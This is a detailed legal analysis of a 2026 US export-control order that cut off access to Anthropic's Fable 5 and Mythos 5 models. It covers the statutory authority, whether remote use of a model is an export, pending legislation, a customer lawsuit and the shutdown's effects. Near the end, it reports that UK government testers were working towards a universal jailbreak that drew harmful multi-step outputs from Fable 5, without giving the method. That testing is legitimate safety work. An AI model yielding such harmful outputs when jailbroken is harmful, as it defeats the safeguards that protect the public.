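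Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. BIS names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a further group that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or the national guard. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on certain military equipment in support of such an organisation. Using Fable 5 to break into a foreign ministry's email does not obviously fit that definition. But the department only needs to show a risk that a military-intelligence end user will get the item, whatever it would be used for.

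The Harvard Law Review called the choice of this section odd, because Lutnick applied a rule about a defined set of countries to every foreign person and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public record offered some basis for finding an unacceptable risk, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But they too knew of no precedent for using that finding to justify a worldwide requirement regardless of country or use.

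The department has a decent answer, which rests on the word "diversion". BIS wrote the section to cover items that might end up with certain countries' intelligence services, and it did not require the export itself to go to one of those countries. Goods often reach a forbidden buyer through an innocent-looking one. For example, a GRU officer could open an account from Berlin under a German name, and Anthropic, which could not check nationality, would be unlikely to notice. This seems to have been the department's reasoning, since Axios reported that Lutnick wrote in his June 26 letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks".

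Critics can reply that almost any useful product could reach China through a third country, so if the risk of diversion alone justifies a worldwide order, the list of countries hardly limits anything. BIS can also require a licence only for "specific" exports, a word that does not naturally describe every export to every foreign person. The department would say that it specified the product and the company. That reading is possible, but it would let BIS block all foreign sales of any company's product by letter.

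The presumption of denial is stronger evidence of a bad fit. It makes sense for the GRU, which the United States would almost never agree to supply. But Lutnick's order also applied it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order also applied it to Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whom the company knew by name and might have needed for the repair.

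Diversion is therefore a better argument for restricting Fable 5 than for restricting Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had vetted. The suspicion about the foreign telecommunications company could justify requiring a licence for that company, or demanding stricter vetting, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a British government laboratory.

### Emerging technology and the missing procedure

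The other authority, section 4817(b)(1), has a different problem because it applies to technology that the government has already identified. In the section, which FindLaw reproduces, Congress told the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Congress plainly had letters like Lutnick's in mind when it allowed interim controls for this purpose, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

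Under subsection (a), the President establishes a standing process in which several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. The process must also include public notice and comment.

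Nobody could have completed all this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days between their release and the letter, and Kessler has said there was no interagency review. The department could argue that some earlier process had identified advanced AI in general, but neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review mentions one. The omitted questions also mattered, because officials who asked how far other countries had progressed would have had to consider open Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7.

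A letter that four House members sent to Lutnick on June 18, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), places the notice requirement in section 4817(b)(2)(B), but it is actually in (a)(2)(C). The provision the letter cites raises a separate problem for the department. It requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology when deciding how strict a control should be, but Lutnick required the same licence for Canada as for North Korea. Congress set a minimum by requiring a licence for countries under embargo, and the department can fairly say that this does not stop it from going further.

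The department's best argument under section 4817 is that an "interim" control is useful because it is quick. If officials had to finish an interagency study and public comment before sending a letter, a dangerous technology could spread around the world first, and Congress can hardly have wanted that.

The statute's wording is against this argument, though it is sensible as policy. Congress attached interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the same sentence also mentions "publishing additional regulations". The natural reading is that a letter covers the period between identifying a technology and writing the full rules for it, which can last for months. Congress had also exempted BIS from ordinary notice-and-comment duties elsewhere in ECRA, so it must have had some reason to restore a comment period for emerging technologies. On the published facts, section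 4817 is the weaker of Lutnick's two authorities.

### What else the department could rely on

Section 744.22, the military-intelligence regulation, is already in force, and BIS can use it without first identifying an emerging technology. If a court rejected the argument from section 4817, the order could still stand under section 744.22 alone, perhaps in a narrower form.

A third provision, Section 4813(a)(15) of the U.S. Code, might support the letter. It gives the department power to "establish and maintain processes to inform persons", individually or by regulation, that they need an export licence. It does not mention countries, military uses or a comment period. The House members asked whether the department was relying on it, but Mayer Brown lists only the other two provisions as the letter's substantive grounds.

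Section 4813(a)(15) refers to processes for informing people that they need a licence, which suggests that the need itself comes from some other rule. If the section let the department require a licence for any item under its control simply by saying so, the conditions in sections 744.22 and 4817 would be pointless, because officials could always avoid them by citing this section instead. Courts also usually judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, so the department might not be able to add this section to its justification later.

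Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on June 15, before the letter was published, that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He added that a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. His assessment is reasonably sound for the department's power to send Anthropic some kind of letter, but less so for this letter, which covered everyone.

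Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company and Anthropic customer whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. Anthropic was not a party. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion alleges that the order goes beyond what ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allow. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after the filing.

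Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faces an obstacle because ECRA also exempts actions taken under it from that Act's judicial review provisions. Legion could still argue that Lutnick exceeded the powers Congress gave him, but such claims are generally harder to win.

IEEPA, the main law behind US economic sanctions, protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from government control, and Legion argues that this protection extends to Fable 5 and its answers. Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code bars the department from using its ECRA powers on items that IEEPA protects, with a narrow exception, and section 4817 repeats the restriction for emerging technologies. These provisions strengthen Legion's argument, although Harvard Law Review described the protection as a limit that the EAR lack. Lutnick's order was about the model itself, for which the protection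 is harder to claim than for an essay the model has written.

Mayer Brown suggested that in future BIS could instead put models above a stated technical threshold into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Officials would first have to decide which abilities concern them and how to measure them, which would take time. The control would then apply to OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Anthropic's.

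## Whether using a model from abroad counts as an export

BIS can send a company a letter requiring a licence for some of its activities, but only if those activities already count as exports. Nearly everyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June had used it only by typing prompts and reading the answers. If answering a foreign user's prompt is not an export, Anthropic needed no licence to keep serving most of its foreign customers, whatever Lutnick intended.

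### What the rules mean by "export"

A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States by any means. Emailing a design file to Lyon is an export, just as shipping a machine there is. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules have long covered software, source code and non-public technical data, so being intangible does not exempt a model.

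A deemed export happens when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", so a release to an engineer in Houston who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

A release happens when someone reveals technology to a foreign person, either by letting them inspect it or by passing it on in speech or writing. A company that shows the engineer its blueprints for a turbine has released technology to her, but one that only lets her walk past the turbine probably hasn't, because she still doesn't know how to build one. "Technology" here covers only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that falls under the regulations, so a history essay or a recipe doesn't count.

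Whether a transaction is an export is a separate question from whether a rule requires a licence for it, since most exports don't need one. The reading closest to the government's, in the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, treats these as one question. The paper told lawyers who use AI that once something is under export control, giving a foreign national access to it counts as an export, whether that person is abroad or in the United States. This is true of blueprints, but whether it is true of a model depends on what the user receives.

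Anthropic could have exported three different things: the weights, the answers, or access to the model while it runs on the company's servers.

### The weights

The export rules fit a model's weights best, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". Copying the weights to a server abroad sends an item out of the country. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release.

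The one decent objection concerns employees in the United States. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs and people mostly can't follow. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. Weights look rather like object code, because an engineer learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. If the exclusion applied, Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco could have kept working on the weights without a licence.

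The objection probably fails, because researchers use weights to study a model, adjust it and build its successor, which is much harder to do with object code. BIS also classified weights as technology when it wrote a control-list entry for them in 2025.

But a control on the weights alone would not have affected Fable 5's users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone sends a prompt. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein adds that over time such a control would make it very hard for American AI companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

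### The answers

A model's answers do leave the server and reach the user. Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might themselves be technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. If a user in Minsk asked for code that breaks into a water company's control system and got it, Anthropic would clearly have released that code to him.

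This theory is closest to what worried officials. But it has several problems as a defence of Lutnick's letter, and the Harvard Law Review essay identifies three. Lutnick named the two models but did not mention their answers. He did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone build. And the dangerous answers did not yet exist on June 12, so a foreign user had at most potential access to them, which BIS does not count as a release.

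The theory also isn't specific to Anthropic. If the code sent to Minsk is controlled technology, it is just as controlled when GPT-5.5 produces it or a human consultant emails it. The theory is also a much stronger argument for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking every answer.

Customers might also make deemed exports themselves, for example if an American manager in Ohio passed a controlled answer to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raised a similar problem for multinational teams, whose members in the United States may have access to a model they are not authorised to share with foreign colleagues.

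### Access to the running model

To reach ordinary users in general, the department needs to show that letting a foreign person use the model is itself an export. Its best argument is the practical one that a foreign intelligence officer who can question Mythos 5 all day gets most of what he would get from the weights, while Anthropic pays for the servers. A control that stops him from having a copy but not from using the model achieves little. The department could add that Congress wrote in ECRA that "export" *includes* sending an item abroad and releasing technology in the United States. The word "includes" leaves some room for other cases.

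BIS "does not consider the provision of cloud computing services to be exports", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), a position it had held for years. For example, when a Korean architect uses an American company's design program through a web browser, the program stays on the company's servers and only the drawings reach Seoul. The Harvard Law Review essay compares a Fable 5 user to a cloud customer because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

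The comparison is imperfect because design software mostly helps the architect carry out her own ideas, while a model can supply knowledge she never had. That difference is a reason to worry about the model's answers, but it doesn't mean the model has moved abroad.

BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. For example, a foreign engineer whose badge opens a room containing blueprints has not received the technology until she looks at them. The department could reply that Fable 5's users had actual access because they used the model every day, but they had access only to its services and could not see how it works.

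The department's most interesting reply is that giving access to a model can slowly transfer the technology through distillation. A laboratory that trains a rival model on enough of another model's answers can acquire much of what that model can do. Anthropic would find this hard to dismiss, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by returning to its comparison with object code. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with slow and difficult work, reverse-engineer it to recover something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, then answering a prompt shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

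This answer is stronger for foreign users inside the United States than for users abroad, because the exclusion only covers deemed exports. Sending object code to France is still an export, so for a user there Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point that it sends no code at all. Distillation also takes an enormous number of prompts. The risk of it might justify a limit on bulk use, or a licence requirement for particular laboratories. One student's questions about the French Revolution would not help a rival developer.

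The EAR do control some services. The 2021 rule that created the military-intelligence controls also restricts what Americans may do to support the intelligence services of the listed countries, even if they export nothing. If BIS had known that a GRU unit was using Fable 5, it could have relied on that restriction without treating the unit's prompts as exports, but the restriction would not have justified cutting off Canada.

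### Hard cases

The table shows how six situations would be treated under the letter's wording and under the usual reading of the EAR, which is how BIS and most export lawyers understood the rules before June. Lutnick's letter covered "sending or taking" the models abroad and "release of the model" to foreign persons. Read strictly, these terms cover no more than the EAR do, so several results depend on whether letting someone use a model counts as sending or releasing it.

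| Situation | Under the letter's wording | On the usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | Licence needed | Probably a deemed export, so the letter can require a licence |
| A developer in Paris calls the model over the internet | Licence needed if use counts as sending | No export of the model |
| A German student in Boston types prompts | Licence needed if use counts as release | No release, so no deemed export |
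| A US citizen uses the model in Berlin | Licence needed if use counts as sending, because the letter covered every destination | No export of the model |
| A green-card holder uses the model in Texas | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Frankfurt | Licence needed | An export, so the letter can require a licence |

The engineer's case would be different if she never opened the weights. A saleswoman at Anthropic on the same kind of visa who has a password to the system, but no reason to use it, has only potential access. Under the usual reading of the rules, she could have kept working without a licence.

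The American in Berlin would be exempt from the deemed-export rule because of her nationality, but that rule applies only inside the United States. If she carried the weights to Germany on a hard drive, she would be exporting them even if nobody else ever saw them. When she uses Fable 5 from Berlin, she takes nothing out of the United States, but the broad reading of Lutnick's letter would still require a licence.

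In the Frankfurt case, the export takes place when Anthropic copies the weights to the server, even if only Americans can log in to it. On either reading, proposals to host Anthropic's models in Europe would therefore need the department's permission under an order like this one.

Suppose instead that the copy was already in Frankfurt when the letter arrived, and that someone in Munich sends it a prompt, so the prompt and the answer both stay in Germany. The letter's terms on reexports and in-country transfers restricted moving that copy or handing it to another company. It is much harder to find anything in the letter that stopped the company from leaving the copy there and letting Germans use it.

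On the usual reading, the department could require a licence for foreign staff who handle the weights and for new copies of them abroad. Its case was weakest for the student and the developer, who were much more like most of Fable 5's foreign users than the engineer was. The department might still persuade a court that a model is different enough from older cloud software to need a new reading, but it would have to explain why it announced that reading in a private letter to one company.

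### Published material and sanctions law

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the EAR do not cover software that its owner has published. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this "a plausible out" because Fable 5 was so widely available, but it seems less promising than that. Anthropic made a service available to anyone who signed up, but it never published the weights, and it offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that users never receive the model, because Anthropic would have to say that the public already had it.

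The exception works much better for an open model such as Kimi K2.7. It could also cover individual answers. If Fable 5 describes a software flaw already in a public catalogue, that information is published no matter who asks for it.

The administration could have tried sanctions law, which covers services more easily. Under IEEPA, the president can regulate many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) already uses this power to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA is a separate statute from ECRA, so an official cannot simply rely on its broader authority in an export letter.

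IEEPA would not have been an easy replacement either, because its exemption for informational materials, which Legion invoked, might cover a model's answers. OFAC could respond that the exemption protects works that already exist, such as a printed book, while a model generates each answer on request. A court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

There were also practical obstacles. The Harvard Law Review essay found that Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information and communications technology, was designed for imports. The order also requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with a restriction that covered citizens of friendly countries such as Norway and New Zealand. And OFAC has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not have acted against one company in quite the same way.

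### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden administration rule, listed model weights under the code 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the entry applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

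The rule supports the department in that BIS evidently believed it could control weights under ECRA, but its approach to cloud services is less helpful. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power to train models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that it did so by presuming that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of a model covered by 4E091. BIS thus tied the restriction to weights it expected to leave the country. If it had thought remote use was already an export, it would hardly have needed the presumption.

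The rule was still on the books in June, although commentators had described it as rescinded. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS only started the process that month and told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. A week before the letter, Holland & Knight (2026) was still explaining how BIS had answered exporters who were unsure which older chip controls remained in force.

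In theory, Lutnick could have told his staff to start enforcing 4E091. That would have revived a rule his own department had condemned for stifling innovation, and the rule would still have controlled only model weights. BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power it arguably lacked in June. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* 369 to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* defines the term as access by a foreign person, through the internet or another network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

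This definition would settle most of the hard cases. The developer in Paris is plainly covered. The German student in Boston is also covered, because the bill does not require the foreign person to be abroad, unless she is in the data centre itself. The American in Berlin and the green-card holder in Texas are not foreign persons, so they could keep their access. The bill would also add remote access to the ECRA clause on informing people individually that they need a licence, so BIS could send a letter about chatbot access without relying on a broad reading of "export".

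Supporters of the bill described the existing law in terms that would have weakened the department's case in court. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said more cautiously that current laws "do not explicitly cover" it. Five months later the department applied its controls to a product that foreigners could use only remotely.

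A court would not treat these speeches as decisive. One chamber's opinion in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. The members were also thinking mostly about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips. The debate still has some weight because Lawler's description matched the bureau's own position on cloud services.

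The debate also suggests that some members didn't notice how broad the bill was. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told colleagues that it concerned "foreign persons of concern", specifically those from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text the House passed has no such limit. A Secretary who found a serious risk could restrict users in every country, as Lutnick tried to do in June. Lawmakers added a duty to keep congressional committees informed, but only about planned regulations, which might not include a private letter to one company.

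The bill has not become law. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced a companion version in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House bill went to the same committee. On November 16, 2026, the Associated Press described the bill only as having passed the House, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

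The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meanwhile restricted some remote access without the bill. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that removed 4E091, requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The export is the shipment of the chips, and the remote customer matters only because of how the chips will be used after they arrive. This approach suggests that BIS still doubts it can license remote use directly.

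It isn't conclusive, though. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". It also points to a provision under which data centres that were already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". That comes close to requiring a licence for the service itself, enforced by a threat to withhold the next shipment. The threat works because a data centre needs more American chips. BIS has no similar leverage over a foreign user of Fable 5, who needs only an internet connection.

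### Legion's lawsuit

A court might have answered this question in *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, which Anthropic's customer filed on June 23. Legion was a useful plaintiff for testing the letter. It is an American company, so it was not itself a foreign person, and according to MLex, it told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. But its Canadian developers were in the same position as the developer in Paris.

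Legion disputed, among other things, that cloud access to a model is a release under ECRA or the EAR. It also said it could not wait for a slow ruling. The Next Web reported that Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI during a suspension cannot catch up later. Legion planned to ask for a preliminary order to stop the government from enforcing the letter while the case continued.

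The judge never had to rule on any of this because Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its account of the dismissal is first-hand but not neutral about the merits. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

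Legion would have had trouble continuing its case, because courts usually dismiss a case as moot when the order in dispute no longer exists. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the requirement back, and that an order lasting 18 days will nearly always end before a judge can review it. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but Legion was a small company whose product was working again, so it had little reason to pay to make them. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate and never asked a court whether answering a prompt is an export. The department therefore remains free to use the same reading in another letter.

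## Why a ban on foreign users shut the models down for everyone

Anthropic complied with a broad reading of the June 12 letter, under which it needed a licence to serve any foreign user. Americans and green-card holders inside the United States could legally keep using both models, but to continue serving them, Anthropic had to tell them apart from everyone else, starting that evening. Serving a foreign person by mistake risked the penalties Lutnick had threatened, whereas cutting off an American would only annoy a customer.

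Wheatley (2026) wrote in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that disabling access globally was the only way the company could be sure of complying. That was true on the first night but is less clearly true of the next two weeks, especially for Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic knew about its users

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, lists the user data the company collected: name, email address, phone number, paying users' payment details, and technical data such as time zone and IP address, which gives a rough location. The list doesn't include nationality or immigration status. The data can indicate where a person lives, works or banks, but that doesn't establish whether the person is a citizen.

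| What Anthropic could see | A foreign person it would let in | Someone it would wrongly shut out |
|---|---|---|
| A card from an American bank | A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa | An American in Texas who pays with a British card |
| An internet address in the US | A German student in Boston, or anyone abroad who routes traffic through an American server | An American in Ohio whose employer routes traffic through Dublin |
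| An American phone number | A visitor who bought a phone plan in New York | A green-card holder who kept her French number |
| A work email at a US company | A Tokyo banker on a visa at a Delaware subsidiary | An American at the same subsidiary whose address ends in .jp |

Combining clues about a user's nationality doesn't help much. A Canadian engineer who has lived in Seattle for five years can have an American payment card, phone number, address and employer, so her account looks just like her American neighbour's.

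Anthropic often knew even less about people who used its models at work. Under the same policy, a business that puts its staff's or customers' data into Claude controls that data, and Anthropic only processes it for the business. Some users never log in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools and autonomous agents can send prompts to a model on an employee's behalf. If a Brazilian accountant in Chicago clicks "summarise" in her expenses program and the program calls Fable 5, Anthropic sees a request from an American company's software.

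### What a nationality check would have required

A driver's licence, the identification most Americans carry, usually can't prove citizenship. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* pointed out that licences in most states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A passport would work, but many Americans don't have one. A birth certificate has no photograph, so it can't show that the person uploading it is the person named on it. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum would each have needed different papers, which would also have had to be checked.

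Some people suspected that Anthropic was already building such a system, because it had just added a clause to its privacy policy about verifying users' age or identity. The law firm HSF Kramer presumed the clause was an attempt to comply with the order. But Anthropic updated the policy on June 8, four days before the letter, and had announced in April that it would use a company called Persona to check identity documents and selfies. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout" and would affect only a small subset of users.

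The new checks would not have helped much anyway. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, they start on July 8 and apply only to consumer accounts. They don't cover Team and Enterprise customers or developers who build on Anthropic's models, whose accounts make foreign users hardest to identify.

Even this limited plan lost Anthropic some goodwill. Researchers had found that Persona checked users' biometric data against government watchlists, and Discord, the chat service, had dropped its plan to use Persona. At least one Claude user said on X that they were leaving over Persona. A citizenship check for every user would have been far more intrusive than checking the ages of a few, but nobody has published an estimate of how many users would have refused it.

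The check would also have had to be extremely accurate. If, hypothetically, 10 million foreign persons had applied for access and the check had wrongly passed one in a thousand, Anthropic would have served 10,000 people without a licence. The government can generally impose a civil fine for an export violation without proving intent, so an honest effort to comply would have been only a partial defence.

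### Whether a narrower shutdown was possible

Blocking users by country was the quickest alternative, but it would not have satisfied Lutnick's letter, which also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many websites already block users this way, and Anthropic could probably have blocked foreign internet addresses that night. Most Americans would have kept Fable 5, but so would a German student in Boston and engineers on work visas. A country block might have been enough if Lutnick had restricted only shipments abroad.

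On the usual reading of the export rules, a country block was enough, because answering the student's prompt exported nothing. But the same reading left the developer in Paris free to carry on, so Anthropic would have needed no block at all. A country block made sense mainly as a compromise, and Anthropic's lawyers understandably didn't want to propose one to a Commerce Secretary who had reportedly said that taking the models offline was the goal.

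A second possibility was to admit only verified American organisations, as eventually happened with Mythos 5. After Lutnick's letter of June 26, a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic was "working to provision the approved set of providers", so the company evidently could restrict the model to a list. But the letter had also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press reported, which removed the hardest part of the job. Under the first letter, a hospital group in Ohio, for example, could have used Mythos 5 only if it kept the model away from every nurse and programmer on a visa.

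Keeping foreign staff at American organisations off Mythos 5 would have been difficult but not impossible. American defence contractors already keep foreign staff away from controlled designs, and a bank could have named twenty citizens on its security team and promised in writing that nobody else would log in. Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5 and could have contacted them one by one. This would have taken days or weeks to arrange, so the possibility doesn't undermine the decision of June 12, but it weakens the claim that no American organisation could have had Mythos 5 until Lutnick issued his list. Neither side has said whether they discussed such an arrangement before then.

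US government bodies would have been the easiest customers to keep. Intelligence agencies already verify citizenship when they grant security clearances, so Anthropic could have relied on their records. Some official use probably continued, because CAISI and the NSA were testing Anthropic's revised safeguards while both models were offline for customers. Allowing ordinary government work too would have preserved some defensive uses, but nearly all of Fable 5's users would still have lost access.

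Anthropic's claim is convincing for Fable 5, a mass-market product, because the company couldn't identify most of its users. Shutting down Mythos 5 was the safe choice, but probably not the only lawful one.

### The withdrawal

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5, using a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It replied at 9:57 pm Eastern time on June 12, but at 9:59 pm he received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. The error came four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, well past the 90 minutes that Anthropic's side says officials had given it by phone. In the meantime the company was presumably still serving foreign users, although the licence requirement had taken effect on receipt of the letter. There's no sign that the department objected to the delay.

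Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption the same night and called the order a misunderstanding. It offered no date for the models' return.

Companies that resold Fable 5 had to withdraw it too. GitHub added the model to its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 9 and suspended it throughout the product on June 12 (GitHub, 2026). The web-hosting company Vercel suspended access through its AI Gateway, which connects developers to many companies' models, and said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would return. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also suspended access on their cloud platforms, according to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni.

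Older Claude models kept working. GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as unaffected, and *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on the small technology blog devtake, reported that they also remained on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Programs that called Fable 5 by name got errors until someone replaced the name with an older model's. For many programs that is a small edit, but checking that the older model did the job as well could take much longer.

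Anthropic's own staff were the only group it could have sorted immediately by citizenship and residency status. American employers must check every new hire's right to work, so the company already had records of who was a citizen or a green-card holder. Its foreign employees lost access to the models for two weeks, until the second letter exempted them. Anthropic hasn't said how many people this affected or what work stopped.

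### What customers lost

Anthropic had many foreign customers. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) put Anthropic's business customers worldwide at more than 300,000 and reported that the company's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. But Fable 5 was three days old on June 12, and few companies can rebuild an important process around a new model that quickly. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and Copilot's business customers couldn't use it until an administrator switched it on. Most companies lost an upgrade they had been testing and went back to the model they had used the week before.

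Legion LegalTech's claim of existential harm looks overstated. The company said it had lost the tool "at the center of its development", Gizmodo reported. Its Canadian developers did lose Fable 5, but they could still use Opus 4.8, and Legion's American competitors had lost Fable 5 too. The order would have put Legion at a much greater disadvantage if Anthropic had managed to sort users by nationality, because rivals with all-American teams would have kept the better model.

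Security teams that used Mythos 5 had a stronger complaint than those that used Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers already passed many security questions to Opus 4.8, so defenders who relied on it lost fairly little. Mythos 5 answered those questions itself, and every Project Glasswing member lost access to it, according to SoftwareSeni. The bank JPMorganChase was a member, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, but it isn't clear whether the bank had moved to Mythos 5 in the three days available. Members could presumably still use the earlier Mythos model from April, which the order didn't cover.

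SoftwareSeni also reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access 11 days after getting it. Its access would have begun around June 1, before Mythos 5 existed, so the agency must have started with the earlier model.

The most serious loss may have been the testing at the UK's AI Security Institute. US officials were worried about holes in Fable 5's safeguards, but their ban shut out a friendly government's testers who were finding them. On June 9, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, posted that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Wheatley quotes him as saying that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

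Other reports of harm are harder to check. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reproduces a post by Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who wrote that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. He didn't name any of the companies or hospitals, and a hospital would have had to move unusually fast to start a pilot after June 9.

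### What customers changed

Opus 4.8 was the easiest replacement, and Anthropic's error message recommended it. But customers who switched to it still depended on Anthropic and could lose access again if the government sent another letter. Changing to another American supplier wouldn't remove the risk either. In a comment to Bloomberg that Gizmodo repeated, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI or any other company.

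Customers who wanted protection from US government action looked at open models, which they can download and run on their own machines. Alex Stamos, who organised the security specialists' letter against the block, said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with suppliers of such models outside the United States. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described coding models from Canada's Cohere and from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu as an "instant second source" for businesses. Stamos talks to many security chiefs and may well be right, but he did not name the companies. The new models show that customers had alternatives, but not that they signed contracts for them.

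Lawyers mostly told customers to prepare for a repeat. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, warned that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, so a customer who lost Fable 5 probably had little claim to compensation. The firm told clients to find out what remedies they had and to plan for losing a model with 48 hours' notice or less. Greenberg Traurig suggested tracing every internal tool that could call a restricted model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it. The advice is sensible, but there are no published figures on how many clients followed it.

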